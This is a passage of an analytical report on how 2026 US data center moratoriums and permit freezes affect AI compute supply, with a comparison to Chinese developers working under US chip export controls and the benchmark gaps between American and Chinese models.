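Counties and towns can restrict construction through their control of land use. SemiAnalysis estimated that by September, local restrictions covered areas where developers planned roughly 20 GW of capacity, although only a small part of that faced delay. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Mesa cites a count by the election site Ballotpedia in which every result except the one in Harwood, North Dakota, favored restrictions or opposed development. Not all of these measures were moratoriums, so the count is a better measure of how widespread local opposition is than of how much construction is now illegal.

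Local moratoriums often last a year or two. Hill County, southwest of Dallas, adopted a one-year halt on data centers and power plants in May. The halt applies only outside city limits, so a developer could still seek a site in one of the county's towns. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium on data centers in July.

The county's moratorium may also be illegal, because Texas counties have only the powers that the state gives them, and those generally do not include zoning. The commissioners voted three to two for it. In *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*, Lee (2026) quotes Shane Brassell, the Republican who leads the county government, as saying "I'm not trying to break the law" and that he had "no other mechanism".

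A developer can challenge a local moratorium in court, even where the government clearly has the power to impose one. A company that already has a permit, or has done substantial construction in reliance on one, can often argue that it has a right to finish. According to Jones Day, the state restrictions also don't prevent companies from enforcing rights they already have.

A landowner can also claim that a long moratorium amounts to taking property without compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on development around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but it suggested that courts might view moratoriums of more than a year with special skepticism. Local governments therefore have a legal reason to keep moratoriums short, and short moratoriums are better suited to delaying particular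 sites than to holding down the supply of compute for years.

### What are the restrictions meant to achieve?

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez called their bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The bill's findings fit that description, quoting the 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and noting that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have expressed support for a pause or slowdown if others joined. However, the bill relies on the shortage of new data centers to slow AI down and does not require any developer to stop training.

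The governors gave different reasons. Hochul's order cites grid reliability, household bills, water use and environmental damage. It mentions AI, but as a source of electricity demand alongside cloud computing and streaming, according to the summary *New York State E.O. 62* (isoclivecivic, 2026). Abbott said he wanted to protect the grid, water supplies and local communities. Hinojosa objects to the industry's "guzzling" of water and electricity and to residents' lack of say. Kotek's orders concern state land and pollution permits. Hill County wanted to give state lawmakers time to reduce the effects of development on rural areas.

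Many of these objections concern where and how companies build. In a March Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area. That does not mean as many wanted AI itself to improve more slowly.

The difference affects how long a restriction is likely to last. A developer can pay for grid upgrades, choose a cooling system that uses less water or agree to contribute to local services. Barkin and colleagues regard most such demands as changes to the price and terms of construction that projects can usually meet. A governor who was concerned about bills and water would then have good reason to lift the restriction, even if the new data centers helped frontier AI improve faster.

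### How much training fits under a 20 MW limit?

The size limits in New York are also meant for large users of electricity. A data center just below one of them could still train a powerful model. The conversion used in the first section gives these figures for a 20 MW site full of H100s, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization:

- Number of chips: 20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300
- Working speed: 14,300 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second
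- Time to perform 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (5.7 × 10^18) ≈ 17.5 million seconds, or about 200 days

With a more realistic allowance for power, the same run would take 250 to 300 days. Newer chips and 8-bit numbers shorten it much more. The table also includes the 50 MW limit in Hochul's order and the larger run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Nesov expected from Anthropic:

| Chips and number format | 10^26 FLOP at 20 MW | 10^26 FLOP at 50 MW | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at 20 MW |
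|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 200 days | 80 days | 8 years |
| H100, 8-bit | 100 days | 40 days | 4 years |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 90 days | 36 days | 3.7 years |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 21 days | 8 days | 10 months |

At 8-bit precision, one 20 MW site with Rubin chips could complete about 17 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, each using more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models required. The site could also complete a larger run in ten months, although that is a long time to wait for a model in a competitive market.

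A 20 MW limit would restrict a developer's total compute more than its individual training runs. A 20 MW site would provide about 70,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic would need 17 such sites to match that total, each with its own land, power and permits. But New York's limits apply to each site, not to a developer's total, so a company willing to pay more could build many small data centers at separate sites. The federal bill would be harder to avoid this way because its "at scale" test has no minimum size.

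To keep the permitted compute constant as chips became more efficient, lawmakers would have to lower a 20 MW limit to about 14 MW after one year and 10 MW after two.

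## How much capacity have the restrictions delayed or moved elsewhere?

The restrictions of 2026 have so far delayed only a small part of American data center construction. In October, SemiAnalysis estimated that moratoriums would probably delay about 2.3 GW, or 6% of the 38 GW it expected to open nationwide in 2027. That estimate leaves out Texas's eight-week freeze on environmental permits, which could have delayed at most a similar amount. Texas may begin a longer freeze in January. Most of its effect would appear in 2028, and the freeze would reduce the world's compute only if buildings were scarcer than chips, power and money.

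### SemiAnalysis's audits

SemiAnalysis reviewed each planned project in areas with local restrictions. In September, it found about 20 GW of planned capacity in these areas and expected delays to only 1.5 GW of it (7.5%), according to Barkin and colleagues. By October, about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW (11%) was delayed, all of it from three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

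SemiAnalysis estimated that New York's executive order alone had delayed nearly 1 GW (cited in Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). The October total may already include this capacity. If it doesn't, adding it brings the total to less than 3.5 GW.

The number of moratoriums is a poor measure of their effect. Local governments passed 173 in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, and more than 300 were in place by October. About one project has been delayed for every hundred moratoriums.

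In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe how their firm tracks data center projects. Its software monitors thousands of city, county, state and utility websites for new filings, and its analysts compare the filings with satellite images. The analysts also visit some sites, follow opposition groups on social media and ask regulators for records that exist only on paper. They usually take a project seriously once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a source of power and approved permits. A pause affects a project in a restricted area only if the developer still needs an approval that officials have stopped giving, and needs it before the pause ends.

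SemiAnalysis sells this data to technology companies, equipment makers and investors, and its free articles advertise the paid product. Many of its customers have a financial stake in the construction boom. They would also lose money on a bad forecast, which gives the firm a reason to report real delays, and it has reported several. But its full project list is behind a paywall and it does not disclose its whole method, so outsiders largely have to trust its assessment of each project. This kind of audit also misses any project that a developer never proposed, or quietly moved, because of a moratorium.

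SemiAnalysis's forecasts of total construction are high. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. Epoch AI expected all US AI data centers to need no more than 30 GW by late 2027. SemiAnalysis may be counting data centers that do little AI work. The investor Brad Gerstner thought its 2027 forecast was too high and guessed that companies would build only about 25 GW.

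The delays are small on either forecast. If 2.3 GW of the 50 GW opens late, the world will be missing less than 5% of its compute until it does. Under the growth account used earlier, that would set AI progress back by less than a week. On Gerstner's guess, 2.3 GW would be 9% of the year's additions, and the setback would be at most 11 days.

### Why most projects escaped

Tom's Hardware attributes the small effect to moratoriums that miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline".

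A moratorium delays little capacity if nobody was about to build in the area it covers. At least four Indiana counties had enacted moratoriums by April 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues knew of no data centers in those counties and no projects past an early stage. In April, Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. Developers had plans for less than 5 MW in the entire state.

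Other projects already had the approval that officials stopped giving, or their developers had a legal right to finish work they had started. Others will not need the approval until after the moratorium expires. For example, a one-year moratorium passed in 2026 does not delay a developer that plans to apply for a building permit in 2028.

Restrictions become harder to escape in these ways as they last longer and cover whole states. In November, Barkin and colleagues still thought the September audit's broad conclusion held, but they noted that Texas and Oregon had both extended their restrictions since the audit. They also looked at 20 nominees for governor in the fall elections. Nine wanted to pause new construction and the other 11 wanted to attach conditions to it, with little difference between the parties.

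### From a permit freeze to missing compute

Developers need permits early in a project, so a freeze on permits takes a long time to reduce the supply of compute. Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks energy and data center projects, puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The whole process can take more than four years from the purchase of land. Inexperienced builders often underestimate how long projects take. The developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took ten or eleven, which was still very fast for the industry.

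Suppose a developer needs an air permit in January 2027 and can open its site 12 to 18 months after getting it, between January and July 2028. If the state issues no permits until September 2027, the site would open between September 2028 and March 2029 instead. Construction would look normal throughout 2027, because the sites opening that year got their permits earlier. Any effect on AI models would come later still, since the developer first has to install chips and train a model on them.

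SemiAnalysis's forecast suggests that a permit freeze could stop much more of the capacity due in 2028 than in 2027. On November 1, Barkin and colleagues reported that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in their top 20 states was already under construction. A freeze could still stop the remaining 8 GW or so, but some of that was likely to miss 2027 anyway because construction takes at least a year. For 2028, they expected the whole country to add 62.2 GW, most of which builders had not yet started.

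### The Texas freeze

Texas is the most important test of a state restriction because SemiAnalysis expects the state to have about 18 GW of capacity in 2028, close to 30% of the US total.

Days after Texas Governor Abbott halted new grid connections in August, the energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 49.8 GW of data center projects, or 20% of the US pipeline, at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*; Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Patel adds that the delay could cost projects up to $15 billion.

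The two figures imply a national pipeline of about 250 GW, four times what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Much of the capacity at risk was therefore years from opening, and some of it would never have opened. The cost is also small for projects of this size, at about $0.3 billion per gigawatt. That is less than 1% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of computing equipment and its building.

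The permit freeze that followed in September was potentially more serious because it also delayed on-site gas power. With both restrictions in force, a new project had no easy way to get power.

Texas did not fully enforce Governor Abbott's permit freeze. FracTracker and Public Citizen counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after his order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Regulators later suspended about half that number. One data center may need several permits, so the 35 actions may represent fewer than 35 projects.

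Before the election, Barkin and colleagues thought that some projects could absorb the delay from Texas's permit freeze if permits resumed around December 10. Regulators resumed their reviews almost a month before that date (Foxhall, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). SpaceX's Starbase project, worth $24 billion according to *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026), got its air permit soon afterwards, so the freeze is unlikely to have delayed it by much more than eight weeks.

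The halt on grid connections has lasted longer, at just over four months so far.

Governor-elect Hinojosa's promised moratorium could delay far more capacity than Abbott's permit freeze did. The table gives rough upper limits. It assumes that Texas's 18 GW would otherwise open at an even pace during 2028, or 1.5 GW a month, and that every project slips by the full length of the freeze:

| Texas permit freeze | Length | Capacity that slips past 2028 | Share of US additions in 2028 | Setback to AI progress |
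|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 21 to November 16, 2026 | 8 weeks | 2.8 GW | 4% | 5 days |
| January 19 to May 31, 2027 | 4.3 months | 6.5 GW | 10% | 13 days |
| January 19 to September 1, 2027 | 7.4 months | 11 GW | 18% | 23 days |

The last column again uses the simple growth account. It overstates the average setback because it applies the percentage missing from one year's American construction to all the world's compute. A single developer could lose more than the average if its next large site was in Texas.

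The actual delays should be smaller than those in the table, since many projects already have their permits or won't need them until later. Developers also have about nine weeks between the end of Abbott's freeze and Hinojosa's inauguration to obtain permits, and those with complete applications have a strong incentive to act quickly.

Estimates of the capacity exposed to restrictions are much larger than estimates of actual delay. Barkin and colleagues calculated that roughly 30 GW planned for 2028 was in states where a candidate who favored a pause was running. If the less restrictive candidate won each race, the exposed capacity would fall to 5.7 GW. Hinojosa's victory left Texas's 18 GW exposed. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that 41% of planned US capacity is in states that back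 a pause.

In SemiAnalysis's October audit, only about a tenth of the exposed capacity faced a delay. A statewide freeze will probably delay a larger share, because developers cannot avoid it by moving to the next county. The size of the increase depends mainly on how long the freeze lasts.

### When another shortage comes first

A permit restriction reduces compute only if it leaves buildings scarcer than chips, power or money. Suppose that chip factories make enough chips in a year to fill 45 GW of data centers, while builders can finish 50 GW:

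| | Buildings ready | Chips available | Capacity that comes online |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50 GW | 45 GW | 45 GW |
| Restriction delays 3 GW | 47 GW | 45 GW | 45 GW |
| Restriction delays 10 GW | 40 GW | 45 GW | 40 GW |

In this example, the first 5 GW of delays has no effect on the total.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processors could become the main constraint on compute in 2027 and 2028, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. If they are right, the 2.3 GW of delays may barely reduce the world's compute, because the chips could go into other buildings. But a company whose new building is late may not find another with enough power and the right cooling, and its chips could sit unused for a while.

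Shortages of power and electrical equipment already delay many projects. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that power and other constraints are delaying even more projects than moratoriums are. In several metropolitan areas, a new grid connection takes seven to ten years. Some large makers of electrical equipment have sold out their main product lines for the next three to four years, and one part for large transformers can take three to five years to arrive.

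Large developers have found ways around these shortages. They order transformers before they start building, pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, buy from Chinese manufacturers and generate their own power. Smaller companies with less cash have fewer of these options. A moratorium adds little delay to a project that would have waited years for power anyway, but refusing an air permit can seriously set back a project that planned to generate its own power instead of waiting for a grid connection.

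Oracle's Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico, ran into several obstacles at once, but none of those that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe was a moratorium. The campus was to run on two gas plants, each designed to emit slightly less than the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that trigger stricter permitting rules. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They postponed their decision on the permits after receiving more than 7,000 public comments, and in April 2026 Oracle withdrew the permit applications and switched to fuel cells.

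Fuel cells pollute much less, but these also needed gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico's State Land Office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029. Ordinary permitting and local opposition had together delayed the campus about as long as the longer local moratoriums last.

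### Did half of the data centers due in 2026 slip?

In spring 2026, many news outlets reported that half of the US data center capacity due that year would be late or canceled. The claim goes back to Sightline Climate, which warned in February that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be delayed, because as much as 11 GW showed no sign of construction and only 5 GW was under way. Bloomberg then used Sightline's US data, which showed about 5 of the expected 12 GW under construction, in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Other outlets turned this into headlines about cancellations.

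Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute both parts of the calculation. They found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. They also argue that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, one developer had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those that developers build to lease.

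The Texas grid queue has the same problem. It held more than 410 GW of requests in April 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues considered 311 GW of that to be "phantom" demand.

Both firms may be right, because Sightline compared announcements with construction, while SemiAnalysis tried to predict which projects would open. More than a quarter of the 110 projects that Sightline tracked for 2025 fell behind schedule, yet the industry added a record amount of capacity that year.

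SemiAnalysis's approach is more useful for estimating the effect on compute, because canceling a project reduces supply only if someone would otherwise have built it. The same applies to moratoriums, since some of the projects that local governments have blocked would never have opened.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

Money could also become the tightest constraint. In early November, falling share prices wiped out about $3 trillion in market value. President Trump blamed the Democrats' election victory, and some commentators said investors feared stricter regulation of AI.

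MacCarthy and Klaus think investors were mainly worried about profits. AI stocks had already begun to fall in October, when the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 17% soon afterwards. This timing at least partly supports their view, although their article is an opinion piece that welcomes slower construction. But the larger fall came right after the election, so both explanations may be partly true.

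If investors sold because they expected more moratoriums, the restrictions could slow construction by making it harder to finance, long before an official refuses a permit. SemiAnalysis's audits would not detect that effect. If investors sold because revenue looked too low, developers would have built less anyway, and some moratoriums would block only projects that nobody was willing to fund. MacCarthy and Klaus give the example of an industry that plans 1,000 data centers when it can support only 100. Blocking the other 900 would not hurt the industry in the end.

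Construction should take some time to respond. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that companies signed just under $1 trillion of binding data center leases between January and mid-October 2026. A developer with a signed lease and a half-finished building has strong reasons to keep building unless its tenant or lender fails.

### Moving to another county or state

A developer that meets resistance in one place can often build in another. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, large companies buy land in several places in advance. If a local government seems likely to reject a project, the developer often withdraws before the vote so that opponents elsewhere cannot cite the rejection. It then moves to a friendlier county, submits a different design, or chooses land where it needs fewer approvals. The compute still comes online, perhaps some months late.

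Developers have plenty of other places to build. A map published by Davis and Olson shows 539 planned data centers and 181 under construction across the continental United States, with the greatest concentrations in Northern Virginia, Texas and Georgia.

Replacing a whole state's capacity would be much harder. If none of Texas's 18 GW opened in 2028, other states would have to build about 40% more than the 44 GW they already expect that year. Developers could send transformers and chips ordered for Texas to other sites, but they could not move a grid connection or a gas pipeline. Most of the capacity would probably arrive late, and some might return to Texas once the freeze ended.

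A state can also push developers away without a freeze. Texas state senator Joan Huffman has filed a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers, according to Focal News. If the bill passed, companies could still build in Texas, but other states would become relatively cheaper.

### Moving to another country

Opponents of a federal moratorium often argue that it would send construction abroad. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge makes this case in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Many countries can supply the land, electricity, cooling and fiber connections that data centers need, though not the advanced chips. Purser points to the Gulf states, which see AI as a source of income after oil. Saudi Arabia has set aside $40 billion for AI investments, and the Middle East's data center capacity is forecast to grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years.

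At its planned pace, the Gulf could take over little of the American buildout. Its planned increase of 2.3 GW over five years equals about three weeks of US construction at the rate SemiAnalysis expects for 2027. SemiAnalysis forecasts 38 GW for the United States that year and just over 50 GW for the world, which leaves about 12 GW for all other countries combined. To replace a year of American construction, those countries would have to build about four times as much as planned, while facing the same shortages of transformers and turbines.

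Other countries could speed up construction if American companies brought them money and equipment, so the loss would shrink over time. Purser accepts that a moratorium might slow the growth of data centers somewhat, but expects AI development to continue. That seems right for the long run, but in the first year or two a national freeze would probably reduce worldwide construction much more than Purser suggests, especially if the federal bill's ban on exporting AI hardware also took effect.

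### Singapore's pause, 2019 to 2022

Singapore, a city-state about the size of New York City, paused new data center development from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about energy and land use. Companies kept building elsewhere in the region. Purser notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and expects an American moratorium to have a similar effect.

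Malaysia was the obvious place for companies to go because its southern state of Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a data center there can serve customers in the city with almost no extra delay. Singapore's pause very likely caused some of Malaysia's data center growth, but there are good reasons to doubt that it caused most of it.

Singapore's pause on data center approvals cannot have displaced more capacity than companies would otherwise have built there, and land was scarce even before 2019. Cloud companies also invested in Thailand, which is much farther from Singapore than Malaysia is and a less natural substitute. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the pause was nearly over, and the AI boom that followed would have brought data centers to Malaysia even if Singapore had never stopped approving them.

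The Asterisk essay's investment figure covers three countries and does not separate relocated projects from those new to the region. A better estimate, which the essay does not attempt, would trace where each project planned for Singapore before the pause went.

Singapore's experience is a reasonable guide to what happens when a county or a small state stops data center construction, since companies can build just across the border and use the same chips there. It is a poor guide to a nationwide American freeze, because no neighboring country could absorb that much construction.

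## What happened to AI developers who were cut off from chips?

No construction freeze has lasted long enough, or covered enough of the world, to show how a compute shortage affects AI developers. The closest case is China, where US export controls have limited access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese developers have still typically stayed less than a year behind American ones. In early December 2026, their best model trailed by about three months on general benchmarks, though the gap appears wider on harder tests. But the controls never cut Chinese developers off from chips completely, and those developers could learn from stronger American models, whereas developers at the frontier have no stronger models to learn from.

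### Four years of export controls

The United States tightened its original controls in October 2023. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with about 15% of the calculating power of its H200 but unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These have the calculating power of only about 224,000 H100s, but that figure understates their value for inference, which depends heavily on memory. An H20 may outperform an H100 at inference.

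In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a default policy of refusing such sales, but in January it began to judge them case by case, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains. The BIS rule's conditions include independent testing of every shipment and a list of any remote users from China.

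Chinese companies could also use chips abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. But a Chinese developer could rent somebody else's chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a New York Times finding that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

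A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this kind of rental. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. In terms of H100s:

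- One H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units
- Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- Working speed with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization: 760 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- Time to perform 10^26 FLOP: about five years

The limit is less severe for smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, its best-known model, and 760 H100s could do that much computation in about 11 weeks. Linked data centers count together toward the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work across them.

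The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, so any effect on Chinese models has barely begun.

### How much compute do Chinese developers have?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, less than each of the largest American cloud companies owned. China's share had been falling.

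Other estimates are higher. A companion article from ChinaTalk estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from China's demand for AI, almost the same as a colleague's count of the supply. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the demand estimate involved a lot of guesswork. Across these estimates, all of China's companies together had between 0.6 and 1.6 times OpenAI's 1.74 million.

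Chinese factories cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's chips were also poorly suited to frontier training in 2025, because many had defects and the supply was spread across several developers.

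Rented compute is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is over three times ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country, so nobody outside the cloud companies knows how scarce compute has been for Chinese developers.

The clearest reports of a shortage come from unnamed people. They told The Business Times that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially vulnerable because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

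Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date. One source told The Business Times that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's longer interval is still a forecast, and the source blamed part of Z.AI's existing delay on American developers getting better at stopping others from training on their models' answers, rather than on chips.

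### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by how much earlier an American model reached the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index came from the United States.

Many of the newer studies compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis from spring 2026, combines 17 benchmarks, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relies on METR's time horizons.

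The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI models' offensive cybersecurity skills, as does Barry at Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source and date | What it compared | Gap in months |
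|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models*, spring 2026 | Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models*, spring 2026 | Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
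| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 |

Measurements disagree on whether the gap is growing. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. AISI also found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release and had grown since, and that the pattern is much the same for Chinese models alone.

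Scores suggest that the best American and Chinese models are nearly equal. Stanford's AI Index put the difference at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

Whether the gap grows matters more than its size, because a developer that stays seven months behind is improving as fast as the leaders. If scarce compute had slowed Chinese developers to 56% of the leaders' pace, the simple growth account's estimate for a full compute freeze, they would have fallen about five months further behind each year, or 21 months over four years. The gap did not grow by anything close to that much. But these developers kept acquiring chips, so their record cannot show whether the 56% estimate is right.

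The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind over 29 days because Moonshot released nothing better. If no Chinese model improved on K3.1 Pro until Kimi K4 arrived in July 2027, the gap would reach about ten months just before that release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly warns of a gap of up to nine months.

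A gap of several months behind the frontier does not by itself show that a developer lacks chips. Amazon faces no export controls and owns far more chips than any Chinese developer. Yet Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Benchmarks that flatter followers

On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose itself, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its list of tests in advance, found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

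The difference came mostly from newer and less public tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public science exam, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

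Moonshot's results show a similar pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 real flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

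A developer can raise its model's benchmark scores without making the model much better in general, by training it on tasks like those in well-known benchmarks or by leaving test questions in the training data. American developers can do this too, but *How far behind are open models* suggests that large closed developers rely less on benchmarks because they have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

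Some errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. People who run private tests often use independent hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and these companies sometimes run open-weight models badly. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) also reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working attacks. A cybersecurity test may therefore understate the company's general progress.

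The gap in early December was probably longer than three months. In the LessWrong analysis, public tests understated the gap by nearly a factor of two. If the index Raschka used understated it as much, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to six months behind.

### Copying as a substitute for compute

In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. This can save a great deal of compute, because a model learning by reinforcement learning may need many failed attempts before it solves a hard problem, and each attempt uses compute. The stronger model's answers provide worked solutions from the start.

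Followers save on research in a similar way. When OpenAI released a reasoning model in September 2024, every other developer learned that the approach worked. DeepSeek matched several of the model's scores about four months later. It still had to work out many details, but it could skip some of the ideas that OpenAI had tried and dropped. Since experiments take more of a developer's compute than final training runs do, followers may save more compute on research than on training.

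Epoch AI's data show how little compute Chinese developers have needed to get close to the frontier:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
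| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Three months after GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of its score with about a sixteenth of the compute. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, three months would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6. The lower score explains some of the remaining tenfold difference, and copying or good methods at Moonshot may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI also labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. OpenAI reached 140 points with a similarly small run for gpt-oss-120b, although it had larger models of its own to draw on.

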